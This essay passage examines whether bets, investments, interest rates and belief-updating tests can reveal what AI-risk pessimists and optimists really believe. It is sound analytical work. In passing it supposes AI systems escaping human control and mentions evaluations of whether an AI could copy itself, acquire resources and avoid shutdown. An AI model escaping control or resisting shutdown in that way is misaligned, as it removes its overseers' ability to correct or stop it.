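When critics say that money explains their views, optimists can reply that they held those views before they had any money to protect. Barnett says this about his scepticism, and Amodei says something similar about his mixture of hope and worry. Amodei writes that he joined the field in 2014 because he thought AI would speed up medical research, and that by 2016, about five years before he co-founded Anthropic, he was working on AI's risks.

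If he is right about the dates, his shares in Anthropic can't have produced either view. His reply is weaker against other motives, because he already had a career in AI by 2016. It also leaves open whether his stake now discourages him from reconsidering a view he first reached honestly. A person can become an optimist for good reasons at 25, join an AI company because of that optimism, and by 40 own so much of the company that she has a strong financial reason not to reconsider. The same doubt applies to Yudkowsky, whose salary could discourage him from reconsidering his own view.

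People also tend to remember their past opinions as closer to their present ones than they were, so dated records are better evidence than memory. Amodei has such a record of his worry, a 2016 paper on AI's risks that he helped write. A more useful record would show when he first concluded that starting another leading AI company would make the world safer, and how confident he was before he owned part of one.

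## Can bets and investments test what pessimists believe?

Some economists propose asking people who say that AI may well kill everyone to bet money on it, to test whether they believe it. Anyone can state a high p(doom) for free, and someone who resigns from an AI company may be objecting to her employer as much as to AI. A bet specifies an event and a date, and whoever is wrong has to pay.

An ordinary bet on extinction doesn't work, though. Suppose Ruth, the safety researcher who puts the chance of extinction by 2040 at 40%, bets her colleague Tom $100 that nobody will be alive then. If she is right, neither of them will be alive to settle the bet. If she is wrong, she owes him $100. She can only lose, so she should refuse at any odds, even if she is certain that everyone will die.

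An up-front bet is meant to fix this by paying the pessimist first. Tom gives Ruth $100 now, and she pays him back a larger sum if the world survives. If the world ends, she has had the $100 to spend and never has to repay Tom.

### Three up-front bets

In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan, who considered Eliezer Yudkowsky's fears fanciful, paid him $100. Yudkowsky has to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface then. He saw the bet mainly as one on interest rates. Doubling money in thirteen years takes a real return of about 5.5% a year, and he thought real interest rates were very unlikely to get that high.

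Yudkowsky made this bet, the most famous one on AI doom, partly as a joke. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, one that a computer program wouldn't win a match at Go and one that Donald Trump wouldn't win the presidency, while Caplan kept winning his. Yudkowsky explained under Caplan's post that he wanted to exploit this pattern by having Caplan bet on the world's survival. He added that the bet didn't necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance" on his part.

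The next bet was more serious. Vasco Grilo, who puts the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year, looked for someone very worried about AI to bet against and thought of Greg Colbourn. Colbourn believed that human-level AI was zero to five years away and would then have about a 90% chance of leading to doom. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) sets out the terms. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, he must pay €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, to Grilo or an organisation of Grilo's choice.

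Colbourn has since made a similar bet with Caplan, for $250 now against $500, adjusted for inflation, on 1 January 2030. Caplan (2026) writes in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that Yudkowsky has legions of disciples, but that nobody else had tried to make this bet with Caplan since 2017.

### What someone must believe to accept

We can work out how likely extinction must seem before an up-front bet is worth taking. Let X be the amount the pessimist receives now and Y the amount she repays after t years if the world survives. Let r be her real discount rate, the yearly return above inflation that would make her indifferent between having money now and having it later. If she puts the chance of extinction by then at p, she expects to repay with probability 1 − p, and a repayment t years away is worth Y/(1 + r)^t to her today. She breaks even when

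X = (1 − p) × Y/(1 + r)^t

and solving for p gives the break-even probability:

p* = 1 − (X/Y)(1 + r)^t

The pessimist expects to gain if her p is above p*, and an optimist with the same discount rate expects to gain if his is below it. In all three bets X is half of Y, so the differences in p* come from the length of the bet and the discount rate. The table treats the newest bet as lasting four years, though it is slightly shorter.

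| Bet | r = 0 | r = 2% | r = 5% | r = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan–Yudkowsky, 13 years | 50% | 35% | 6% | below zero |
| Grilo–Colbourn, 3.67 years | 50% | 46% | 40% | 29% |
| Caplan–Colbourn, 4 years | 50% | 46% | 39% | 27% |

The 2017 bet is very weak evidence of Yudkowsky's p(doom), because the estimate it implies depends on his discount rate. If his rate was 2%, accepting the bet implies an estimate above 35%, but at 5%, it implies only an estimate above 6%. At rates above about 5.5%, even someone who considered extinction impossible should have taken the money. Many people pay a higher rate than that on credit card debt. The economist Scott Sumner asked under Caplan's post how the bet differed from any other loan, since mortgages would also go unpaid if the world ended. He thought its value lay in getting two prominent people to go on record.

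Colbourn's bets are stronger evidence of his beliefs, because repaying double after four years is like borrowing at 19% a year. He would need an unusually high discount rate, or a fairly high p(doom), to find that attractive. His bets also involved more money than the 2017 bet, which one reader had mocked for backing a sincere belief about the most important issue of the day with a trivial sum.

### Why saving the money defeats the purpose

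All this assumes that the pessimist spends the money. Suppose that Ruth instead puts Tom's $100 in an account with $100 of her own so that she can repay him. If the world ends, she dies with the $200 unspent, and if it survives, she gives it all to Tom. Either way, she has had $100 less to spend than if she had refused the bet. To benefit, she has to spend Tom's money before the end and plan to repay him out of later earnings.

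The bet is best for Ruth if she spends everything, but that is also when Tom has the least reason to expect his money back. Grilo dealt with this problem by working out how much default he could tolerate. At a real return of 5% a year, €10,000 in shares would have grown to about €12,000 by the time Colbourn had to pay, so Grilo needed to expect only 60% of the €20,000 to do as well. He guessed he would get 90%.

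Colbourn met the condition about spending, because the money went straight to PauseAI. He thought money given to PauseAI in 2024 would do far more good than twice as much in 2028, because it might help prevent the catastrophe. But a reader objected that he could have borrowed €10,000 elsewhere and repaid about €15,000. Colbourn answered that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income, and that loans against his cryptocurrency cost around 10% a year and might become more expensive. He also expected his risky investments to more than double in value if the world survived.

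Colbourn's main motive was to show that he was serious. Another reader thought it slightly bad to present a bet as a test of belief when the bettor accepts a financial loss in exchange for publicity. Colbourn denied that he was accepting a loss, since he put the chance of never having to repay at about 50%. On that estimate, his expected repayment was €10,000, the amount PauseAI had received. He probably does believe that the danger is great and near, but the publicity, his trouble getting loans and his hopes for his investments also gave him reasons to bet, so an observer can't infer a probability like 40% from his acceptance.

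### Tyler Cowen's challenge

Up-front bets need two people who trust each other, but anyone can trade on a stock exchange. The economist Tyler Cowen has repeatedly asked people who worry about AI why they aren't betting that share prices will fall. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (August 2026), he suggests keeping most of one's savings in shares and spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options. A put gives its owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price until a certain date. If that price is far below the current share price, the put costs little and pays a lot in a crash.

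Cowen argues that most of the bad scenarios would include a period of great alarm before everyone died, and that the owner of a put option could cash in during that period. If no crash came, she could think of the cost as the premium on insurance she hadn't needed. He thinks that bets against the market "reveal your true soul". When worried people don't buy puts, he suspects that deep down they don't expect AI to be so bad.

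He was responding to the journalist Tom Chivers, who had said the challenge missed the point. Chivers's median expectation is that AI will boost the economy enormously, so betting against shares would be a terrible idea. He also sees some risk that AI kills everyone, in which case a winning bet would be useless to him. Share prices could soar until shortly before a disaster, because an AI system on its way to escaping human control might be making its owners very rich.

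A rough calculation shows when Cowen's advice makes sense. Suppose a one-year put costs $1 and pays $50 if the market loses more than half its value, which has a 1.6% chance of happening each year for reasons unrelated to AI. An investor with no worries about AI gets back 80 cents on average. Ruth's p(doom) of 40% by 2040 works out at about 3.6% a year. If she thinks one AI catastrophe in ten would begin with a crash that let her collect the payout, she expects to get back 98 cents, still slightly less than she paid. If she thinks half of them would, she expects $1.70. Her p(doom) is the same in both cases, so whether she should buy puts depends mostly on how she thinks a catastrophe would unfold.

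Cowen's comparison with insurance also has a weakness. People buy fire insurance even though they lose money on average, because they would need the money badly after a fire. But Ruth would receive her winnings when money is worth least to her, unless the crash left time to spend them, for example on an emergency safety project.

Rohit Krishnan, who writes the blog Strange Loop Canon, makes a better argument for Cowen's side. To conclude that no trade would pay off, a pessimist must believe that investors won't come to agree with her before the disaster. If she could convince them even a year before it, prices would move and she could profit. That belief is awkward for campaigners, who are trying to convince people. Krishnan therefore asks why pessimists don't keep buying long-dated puts, unless they expect an almost instantaneous takeover.

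But he also recognizes that puts expire, and that an investor who is right about the crash can run out of money while waiting for it. He first thought Yudkowsky was wrong to say that nobody can trade on this belief, but he changed his mind. Someone who can't predict when the disaster will come, or what will happen before then, has very little to bet on. Krishnan points out that such a belief is also unfalsifiable.

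Cowen's challenge is therefore fair to a pessimist who has savings to protect and predicts years of worsening accidents and public panic, but it is weak against someone who expects a boom followed by a sudden end. Even in the first case, not buying puts is poor evidence of secret doubt, since many people sincerely fear nuclear war and have never changed their investments because of it.

### Doom, or just powerful AI?

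Many people who worry about AI have bet heavily on its success. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) reports that the investment advice he gets from people concerned about safety is mostly bullish. They told him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and he made a profit by doing so. They also told him to take a job at Anthropic for the stock, but he didn't. Some recommend options that pay off if the whole market rises quickly. Their view is the opposite of thinking that AI is a bubble. As Yglesias sees it, they believe that AI will transform the world and that this might kill everyone, and the first belief matters more to an investor.

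Cowen doesn't count such purchases, because shares usually earn a normal return even for someone whose theory is wrong. That is true of a broad fund, but a concentrated bet on AI is risky. Cowen mentions an AI-oriented hedge fund, Situational Awareness, that lost $35 billion in two weeks of July 2026. People who put most of their savings into AI companies have shown that they expect AI to be powerful, but not that they expect it to be deadly, since an investor who thinks AI will cure every disease would buy the same shares.

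Puts don't specifically test for fear of extinction either. They would pay off if AI disappointed and technology shares collapsed, so someone who thinks the whole industry is hype has a better reason to buy them than Ruth does. If Ruth followed Cowen's advice and bought puts, someone who saw only her account might think she was an AI sceptic.

Of the trades described so far, only the up-front bet depends directly on whether people survive, and it also depends on the discount rate. A reader of Caplan's 2017 post described a cleverer version. He said he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and would get $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone created a superintelligent AI that didn't share human values and the world wasn't destroyed. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky should accept only if he thinks the chance of that outcome is below 1%. The bet comes close to testing his central claim, that such an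 AI would kill everyone, but he could also accept because he thought nobody would build one for a very long time.

### What interest rates could reveal

Real interest rates (interest rates adjusted for inflation) might indicate what investors in general believe, even if nobody is asked to bet. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that expecting either explosive growth or extinction should raise these rates. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in twenty years, and even less if they expect to be dead. With fewer people willing to lend, borrowers have to offer higher rates.

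Economists summarise this in a formula called the Ramsey rule:

real interest rate = ρ + σg

Here ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, including for the chance that they won't live to see it, g is the growth rate, and σ measures how much people want to keep their spending steady over time. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Expecting extinction raises ρ, so if every investor shared Ruth's estimate, the extra 3.6% chance of death each year would add roughly 3.6 percentage points to real rates until 2040.

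Some evidence from individuals suggests that people save less when they expect to die sooner. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people responded by saving more and spending more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

In the forum post that preceded their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish put a well-known forecast, which gave a 45% chance of transformative AI by 2043, into a simple model. They assumed a 15% chance that such AI would kill everyone and 30% annual economic growth if it didn't. The model predicted a 30-year real interest rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if nobody expected transformative AI. The actual rate in the United States at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. They concluded that either transformative AI was further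 off than the forecast implied or the market was badly wrong.

Interest rates can be used to challenge people who expect powerful AI soon, but they can't be used to distinguish pessimists from optimists. When Chow and colleagues raised the assumed chance that transformative AI would be deadly from 0% to 100%, the predicted interest rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%. A rate of 6% could therefore mean that investors expected AI to go extremely well or to kill them.

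Other economists doubt that rates would rise. Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), points out that growth can bring better goods as well as more of them. If a dollar will buy a cure for ageing in 2045, people might save more now to have dollars then, and rates would fall. Uncertainty could have the same effect, since people who fear losing their jobs to AI may save as a precaution.

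AI's effect on interest rates also depends on who gets rich from it. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces Caleb Maresca's summary of his model in which AI automates most human work. Growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. An earlier model of his, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), pointed towards higher rates. Because changing the assumptions about who owns what can reverse the result, a low rate is weak evidence about what investors expect from AI.

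Movements in bond yields around AI model releases are also hard to reconcile with the simple theory. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined 30 releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases that led forecasters on the website Metaculus to expect general AI sooner.

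On the simplest reading, the average release either lowered the annual consumption growth that investors expected by about 0.05 percentage points, or lowered the annual probability they gave to an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. An extreme outcome could be either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters, so yields could have fallen because investors thought either one less likely. Andrews and Farboodi also list explanations that involve neither outcome, such as wealthy people saving their gains from AI in government bonds, and say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

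Real rates have risen a lot since Chow and colleagues wrote their post. On 23 November 2026, the 30-year US real rate was 3.19% and the 10-year rate was 2.78%, according to aktiencheck.de's *US-Anleihen* (2026). *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026) reports that four days earlier, the US Treasury sold 10-year inflation-protected bonds at a real yield of 2.903%, the highest at such an auction since July 2002. The 30-year rate is 1.6 percentage points higher than at the end of 2022. In Chow and colleagues' model, a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 would add 1.1 points, so the rise could mean that investors have begun to believe in it, though it could also have other causes.

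Inflation is a more ordinary explanation for the recent rise in interest rates. Prices have been rising quickly, and traders put the chance that the Federal Reserve will raise its interest rate in December at about 95%. RTTNews' *Treasuries Move Sharply Lower Following Hotter-Than-Expected Inflation Data* (2026) reports that the 10-year yield, before adjusting for inflation, rose by 0.119 percentage points on 10 November after consumer prices rose more than economists had expected. The 10-year real rate was also higher in January 2000, at 4.41%, for reasons unrelated to human extinction. Expectations about AI may have contributed to the recent rise, but the rate alone doesn't show whether they did or by how much.

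### Should pessimists be borrowing?

Chow and colleagues note that if the market underrates AI, people who expect advanced AI soon can bet against long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. A bond fund whose price falls by 20% for each percentage-point rise in rates would have lost roughly 30% since the end of 2022. Someone who bet against it would have done well, before costs, even if no investor had changed their mind about AI. The trade fails to pay off if everyone dies before investors notice the danger.

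Borrowing doesn't have that weakness. If someone sees a 50% chance of extinction within a year and borrows $10 at no interest, she expects to repay only $5 on average. It would make sense for her to borrow at any rate below 100%. Caplan says he has never met a pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, and that pessimists who took their view seriously obviously would.

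Whether a pessimist should take out a loan depends on their estimate of the risk. Ruth's estimate of 3.6% a year justifies paying 3.6 percentage points more in interest than she otherwise would. If she would normally pay at most 2% above inflation, she should now accept up to about 6% above inflation, but many personal loans cost more than that. A 50% chance of extinction within four years is a risk of about 16% a year, so someone who believes that should find most bank loans cheap. Caplan's remark is therefore a reasonable question for Colbourn, who did look for loans, but it doesn't show that Ruth is contradicting herself.

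### Would optimists take the other side?

We should ask optimists for the same kind of evidence. By the time of his bet with Grilo, Colbourn had been offering similar terms on X for about a year. He hoped to bet against an "e/acc", an accelerationist who wants companies to develop AI as fast as possible and dismisses fears about it. Instead, the person who accepted was Grilo, who had donated to AI safety for years. Colbourn said he would bet up to $250,000, and several other forum members offered to bet against him, one for a six-figure sum, but still no accelerationist had accepted.

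Accelerationists hadn't necessarily refused the offer. Grilo had seen it only two months earlier, and others may have missed it. An accelerationist who saw it might have wondered whether a stranger who expected to die would keep €20,000 for him. Colbourn looked for a way to guarantee payment, but someone who had consulted a lawyer told him that a contract secured on his house probably wouldn't hold up. If he had placed the full repayment with a trusted third party and accelerationists had still declined, we could reasonably have asked why.

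Accepting would not have revealed much about their doubts either. With a discount rate of 5%, Grilo's side of the bet is attractive to anyone who puts the chance of extinction by the end of 2027 below 40%. That includes people who think it is one in ten million and people who think it is one in five. To separate them, the pessimist would have to offer a much smaller profit. Suppose an optimist with a discount rate of 2% can lend $100 for four years and get back $110. He should accept only if he puts the chance of extinction below about 1.6%. Someone who says 0.1% in public and turns down a guaranteed offer on those terms may have more doubts than he admits. In practice, a 2% chance that the borrower won't pay would be reason enough to refuse, even for someone who saw no risk of extinction.

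Optimists could also sell Ruth her puts. Someone who is sure that AI won't cause a crash should be glad to sell them for slightly more than the usual price, though he would still bear the risk of a crash from other causes.

Caplan could lose on a wider range of outcomes in his bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky suspects that AI will change the world economy drastically but is undecided whether for better or worse, while Caplan expects it to work slowly, like electricity. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* gives the terms. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in any year through 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Both sums rise with inflation, and Karnofsky trusts Caplan to judge the result.

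Nobody pays up front, so the discount rate hardly matters and the odds are easier to interpret. Karnofsky should accept if he puts the chance of feast or famine above one in six, about 17%, and Caplan should accept if he puts it below that. Output would have to grow by a little over 7% a year to quadruple in twenty years, so Karnofsky is betting on something unprecedented. Caplan responds to the idea of extinction by AI with "Bah!", but his bet only commits him to the view that feast or famine is less than 17% likely.

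The bet doesn't test belief in extinction. If either man dies, no money changes hands, although a backup judge will still name a winner. Karnofsky could win because AI made everyone rich, or because AI systems beyond human control were producing huge quantities of goods for themselves. Grilo has also made a narrower bet of the same kind, betting the superforecaster David Manheim $2,000 that US unemployment in 2027 will be below 8%. Both should be alive when that bet is settled, but it is even less relevant to doom.

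### Sincerity, confidence and bias

A large up-front bet on poor terms can be a costly signal of sincerity. Colbourn agreed to pay back €20,000 in less than four years, and a person who privately put the risk at 1% would have had to value the publicity very highly to do the same. Yudkowsky's $200 is too small to be much evidence. Declining to bet is only weak evidence of insincerity, because an honest pessimist may dislike debt, want to keep her savings or put her p(doom) slightly below the break-even point. Some of the forum members who offered to bet against Colbourn were worried about AI but didn't expect it to kill everyone by the end of 2027.

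Bets could measure confidence better if people answered a series of offers. Suppose Tom offers to lend Ruth $100 for fourteen years, and her discount rate is 2%. If her p(doom) is 40%, she should agree to repay up to about $220, but if it is 10%, she should stop at about $147. Tom could raise the repayment step by step and see where she refuses. He would first need to know her discount rate, which he couldn't learn from another fourteen-year loan because she wouldn't expect to repay that after an extinction either. He could ask about a one-year loan, since she sees little danger in the next year, but he would have to assume that her discount rate is the same for longer loans.

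Bias is much harder to detect. A person whose friendships or reputation have pushed her estimate up to 40% will accept the same bets as someone who reached that number by weighing the evidence fairly. If her friends admire her for betting, their approval, which may also have raised her estimate, partly makes up for the money she could lose. A private bet would avoid this problem, but it wouldn't help publicise Colbourn's cause.

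The results won't settle the question either. If people are alive on 1 January 2030, Caplan will collect from Yudkowsky and Colbourn. But Ruth expects him to win, because she thinks most of the danger lies after that date.

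## Do pessimists and optimists update as unbiased people would?

A bet on extinction takes years to settle, but people revise their estimates often, and probability theory limits the patterns an unbiased person's revisions can follow. Researchers can check whether someone's revisions stay within these limits without knowing the true risk, using only a dated record of that person's estimates.

### What an unbiased person can expect to believe later

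Suppose Ruth, the safety researcher who puts the chance of extinction by 2040 at 40%, is certain that she will say 50% next year. She must then think the evidence will justify 50%, so she should say 50% today. More generally, an unbiased person's present probability equals the average of the probabilities she might hold in the future, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. This is called the martingale property.

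Ruth can still predict the direction of her next revision. Suppose each month she has a nine in ten chance of hearing news that raises her estimate by 1 point, and a one in ten chance of hearing news that lowers it by 9 points. Her average change is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, so she has no bias. But her estimate will usually rise, and the chance that it rises five months in a row is 59%. A critic who saw only those five months might think nothing could reassure her.

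Joe Carlsmith, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, gives a similar example in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). You are drifting down a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. Any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, you will pass a sign after a mile. You will probably see no sign, and your risk will then rise to 10%, although you will still expect to survive. Similarly, someone who thinks powerful AI is likely and will probably turn out fine should expect to become more worried as it gets closer. A reader described the opposite case, in which someone who thinks AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone each year until 2050, and none after that, should become less worried every year.

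The martingale property also limits how far people can expect their estimates to move. If Tom puts the chance of doom at 10%, he can't think his estimate is more than 50% likely to ever reach 20%. Otherwise his average future estimate would be above 10%, even if it fell to zero in every other case. In general, the chance that an estimate will ever grow x-fold is at most 1 in x.

This rule is demanding for people with extreme views. Yann LeCun, who puts the chance of doom below 0.01%, should be at least 99% sure that his estimate will never reach 1%. The rule applies to the chance of survival too, so Eliezer Yudkowsky, who puts the chance of doom above 95%, should be at least 90% sure that his estimate will never fall to 50%. Carlsmith makes the same point about people who are nearly certain of doom, and asks whether they really think they are so unlikely to become more hopeful.

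Carlsmith thinks he broke the rule himself. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, then more than doubled it soon afterwards. He had also given a 65% chance that the relevant AI systems would exist by then, so his 5% implied a risk of only about 8% if they did. When he imagined facing machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant.

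His explanation is that a distant danger feels abstract. When a new model comes out, the danger suddenly feels real, even to someone who predicted the model. People could therefore become more alarmed with each release without wanting to be.

A predictable rise also doesn't show which estimate was wrong. If Ruth says 10% now but will surely say 40% after the next release, she may be too calm today or too frightened later. Carlsmith usually trusts his later self, who will know more. But he accepts that someone with a phobia of flying should trust the estimate she made before boarding. He also suspects that people change their minds too slowly mostly for social reasons, such as embarrassment, group loyalty and status.

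Another difficulty is that we can observe only one world. The evidence will tend to push unbiased people's estimates up if AI is dangerous and down if it is safe. Because everyone who follows AI hears much the same news, a thousand pessimists raising their estimates after one alarming event is closer to one observation than to a thousand. To find a bias, researchers need people's estimates on many unrelated questions.

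### Changing one's mind too much

Carlsmith says that on some days he can't see how things could go well, and on others the argument for doom seems oddly specific. One of his readers pointed out that an unbiased person seldom swings back and forth like this for long. An unbiased person who puts the chance of doom at 20% has at most a two in three chance of ever reaching 30%, and one at 30% has at most a seven in eight chance of returning to 20%. The chance of making that round trip ten times is therefore below half a percent.

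The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turned this idea into a general test. They measure movement by squaring each change in a person's probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is zero at 0% and 100% and highest, at 0.25, when p is 50%. For an unbiased person,

expected movement = expected fall in p(1 − p)

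To prove this, let p be her estimate now and q her next one. By the martingale property, the average of q is p, so the average of (q − p)² is the average of q² minus p². Her uncertainty falls by (p − p²) − (q − q²). Since q averages p, this fall also averages the average of q² minus p². In Ruth's example of small rises and rare large falls, both averages are 0.0009 a month.

Suppose a forecaster's estimates go from 10% to 30%, then to 20%, then to 50%. Her movement is 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.14. Her uncertainty rises from 0.09 to 0.25, so the reduction in uncertainty is −0.16. Her excess movement is 0.14 − (−0.16) = 0.30, while an unbiased person's is zero on average.

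This is not enough to show that she is biased, because an unbiased person can also get a surprising run of news. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that when an unbiased person's estimates start at 10% and end in certainty, their total movement will exceed 1.64 at most 5% of the time. Even if our forecaster learned the answer tomorrow and jumped from 50% to 0% or 100%, her total would be only 0.39. Augenblick and Rabin recommend their main test only for data with a total movement of at least 3, which would take 22 paths like hers.

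They applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' estimates moved about 20% more than they should have, and those whose estimates moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do the same in the second half. Most of the volunteers probably had little personal stake in the answers, so excess movement by itself is poor evidence of a motive.

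Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Much of the news about AI, such as a slightly better model or one more worrying test result, is weak evidence about extinction, so we would expect both pessimists and optimists to overreact to it.

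The movement test is also badly suited to finding a motive, because it detects drift back towards 50%, while a motivated pessimist drifts towards doom. If her estimate rises gradually from 10% to 50%, she will seem to move too much. If it then continues to 90%, she will seem to move too little over that stretch, and the two errors will partly cancel out. She can also pass the test while ignoring a whole area of research, as long as she correctly weighs what she does read.

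### Good news and bad news

A more direct sign of a motive would be asymmetric updating, which means giving more weight to evidence for one side than to equally strong evidence for the other. Carlsmith remembers overhearing someone worried about AI say in 2018 that real-world evidence could make them more worried, but only abstract reasoning could reassure them. The remark was casual, but events could only make someone who followed that policy more worried, however well things went.

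Psychologists have mostly reported the opposite asymmetry in how people update expectations about their own lives. The best-known experiment is in Sharot, Korn and Dolan's *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality* (2011). According to Scientific American's *Neural Responses Reveal Our Optimistic Bent*, 19 people aged 19 to 27 estimated their chances of experiencing 80 unpleasant events, such as catching diseases. The researchers then told them how common each event was and asked again. If the true figure was 30%, it was good news for someone who had guessed 40% and equally bad news for someone who had guessed 20%. Participants changed their estimates more after good news than after bad news, and Sharot and colleagues found this pattern in 79% of them.

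Shah, Harris and colleagues argued in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* (2016) that the method can't detect a bias. They simulated people who follow the rules of probability exactly and have no preferences, and these people also seemed to favour good news. One problem is that a person's own risk may differ from the average. Suppose someone puts her own chance of being robbed at 10% and the average at 40%. Learning that the average is 30% is good news for her, but the original method counts it as bad because 30% is higher than 10%.

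Shah and colleagues also ran five experiments and found no evidence of a real bias towards optimism. When they asked about rare pleasant events, people seemed pessimistic, as we would expect if the method produced the pattern. Discover Magazine's *The Myth of the Optimism Bias?* found this persuasive but suggested that the two camps run an experiment together.

In *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, Garrett and Sharot (2017) replied that the method misclassifies few answers, and that the pattern remains when researchers also ask people to estimate the average risk. They said the simulation assumed that almost everyone considers themselves at below-average risk, which didn't match real participants' data. They also objected that Shah and colleagues had made up statistics for pleasant events, such as the chance of attending a friend's birthday party. When Garrett and Sharot compared 32 real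 people with an ideal reasoner, the people departed further from the ideal after bad news than after good news.

*Valence-Dependent Belief Updating* reports the same result for another 27 people, who missed the ideal revision by an average of 5.5 points after bad news and 3.5 after good news. But *Unrealistic comparative optimism* reports a series of studies that looked for motivated optimism and found none. A later paper, *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, reports a failed attempt to reproduce a 2022 finding that the pattern also appears when an event is neither good nor bad.

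People probably do favour good news about their own lives, though less strongly than the first experiment suggested. Either way, Shah and colleagues are right that we can't say someone updated too little after good news unless we know how much she should have updated. Nobody knows how much people should update on news about AI.

These experiments also dealt mostly with personal risks, while p(doom) concerns a risk to everyone. Garrett and Sharot (2014), in *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk*, found that people also updated more on good news than bad about the general population, but that their earlier beliefs could explain this. The asymmetry was robust only for their own risks. Many people are hopeful about their own lives but gloomy about society.

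Climate change is a closer comparison, because it is also a danger to society. *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change* reports that, of about 600 people, 47.2% gave more weight to good news, 32.7% gave more weight to bad news, and the rest treated them equally. The average bias toward good news was small. If people treat news about AI the same way, slightly too much optimism will be more common than too much pessimism. But communities worried about AI may attract people from the roughly one-third who give more weight to bad news.

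### Forecasters who wouldn't budge

The largest attempt to get the two sides to persuade each other was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in summer 2022, before ChatGPT's release. In it, 169 superforecasters and specialists debated questions about threats to humanity. They could win money for persuasive arguments, for predicting the steps that might lead to a disaster, and for guessing what other participants would say. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the specialists put it at about 3%. The tournament counted a fall in the population to below 5,000 as extinction. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. When the institute asked a few participants again in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, most kept their estimates.

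Some of this apparent stubbornness may be reasonable, because hearing a familiar argument again shouldn't change anyone's mind. But people do learn something when an intelligent person hears their best arguments and remains unconvinced, so we would still expect both sides to move somewhat. The tournament may also have been a poor setting for persuasion. Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, thought the organisers had spread the discussion over far too many questions. He also did not notice anyone with much expertise in machine learning, and said that many superforecasters suspected recent progress was hype.

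A smaller exercise, the adversarial collaboration that ended with estimates of 20% and 0.12%, focused on AI alone. Neither side moved much towards the other. The 22 participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and could change their minds. One of the best they found was whether an independent evaluation would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But they expected that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between them. If they were right, both sides could update without bias for years and still disagree widely.

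### Faster progress doesn't always mean more danger

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated how quickly AI companies would increase their spending. Their median guess for the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, but GPT-4 had reportedly cost $63 million by early 2023. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts. If AI that can outperform top professionals at almost all non-physical work arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

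Pessimists sometimes treat such errors as evidence that low estimates of doom are also wrong. But a p(doom) combines the chance that very powerful AI will arrive with the chance that it will then cause a catastrophe. Suppose Tom gives a 50% chance of very powerful AI by 2040 and a 2% chance that it will then kill everyone, so his p(doom) is 1%. If rapid progress convinces him that such AI is certain to arrive by 2040, his p(doom) should rise to 2%. To reach Ruth's 40%, he would also have to decide that the technology is much more dangerous than he thought. Similarly, when the institute asked the superforecasters to assume that human-level AI would arrive by 2070, their median estimate of extinction rose only from 0.38% to 1%.

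Between mid-2024 and mid-2025, Daniel Kokotajlo pushed his forecast for powerful AI back by about a year, but in 2026 he moved it closer again. Some slipping is normal, though critics sometimes mock people whose dates keep moving back. Suppose someone thinks human-level AI is equally likely to arrive in each of the ten years from 2027 to 2036. Her median date is the end of 2031. If it hasn't arrived by the start of 2029, eight equally likely years remain, so her median should move to the end of 2032, a year later, even if she has learned nothing else.

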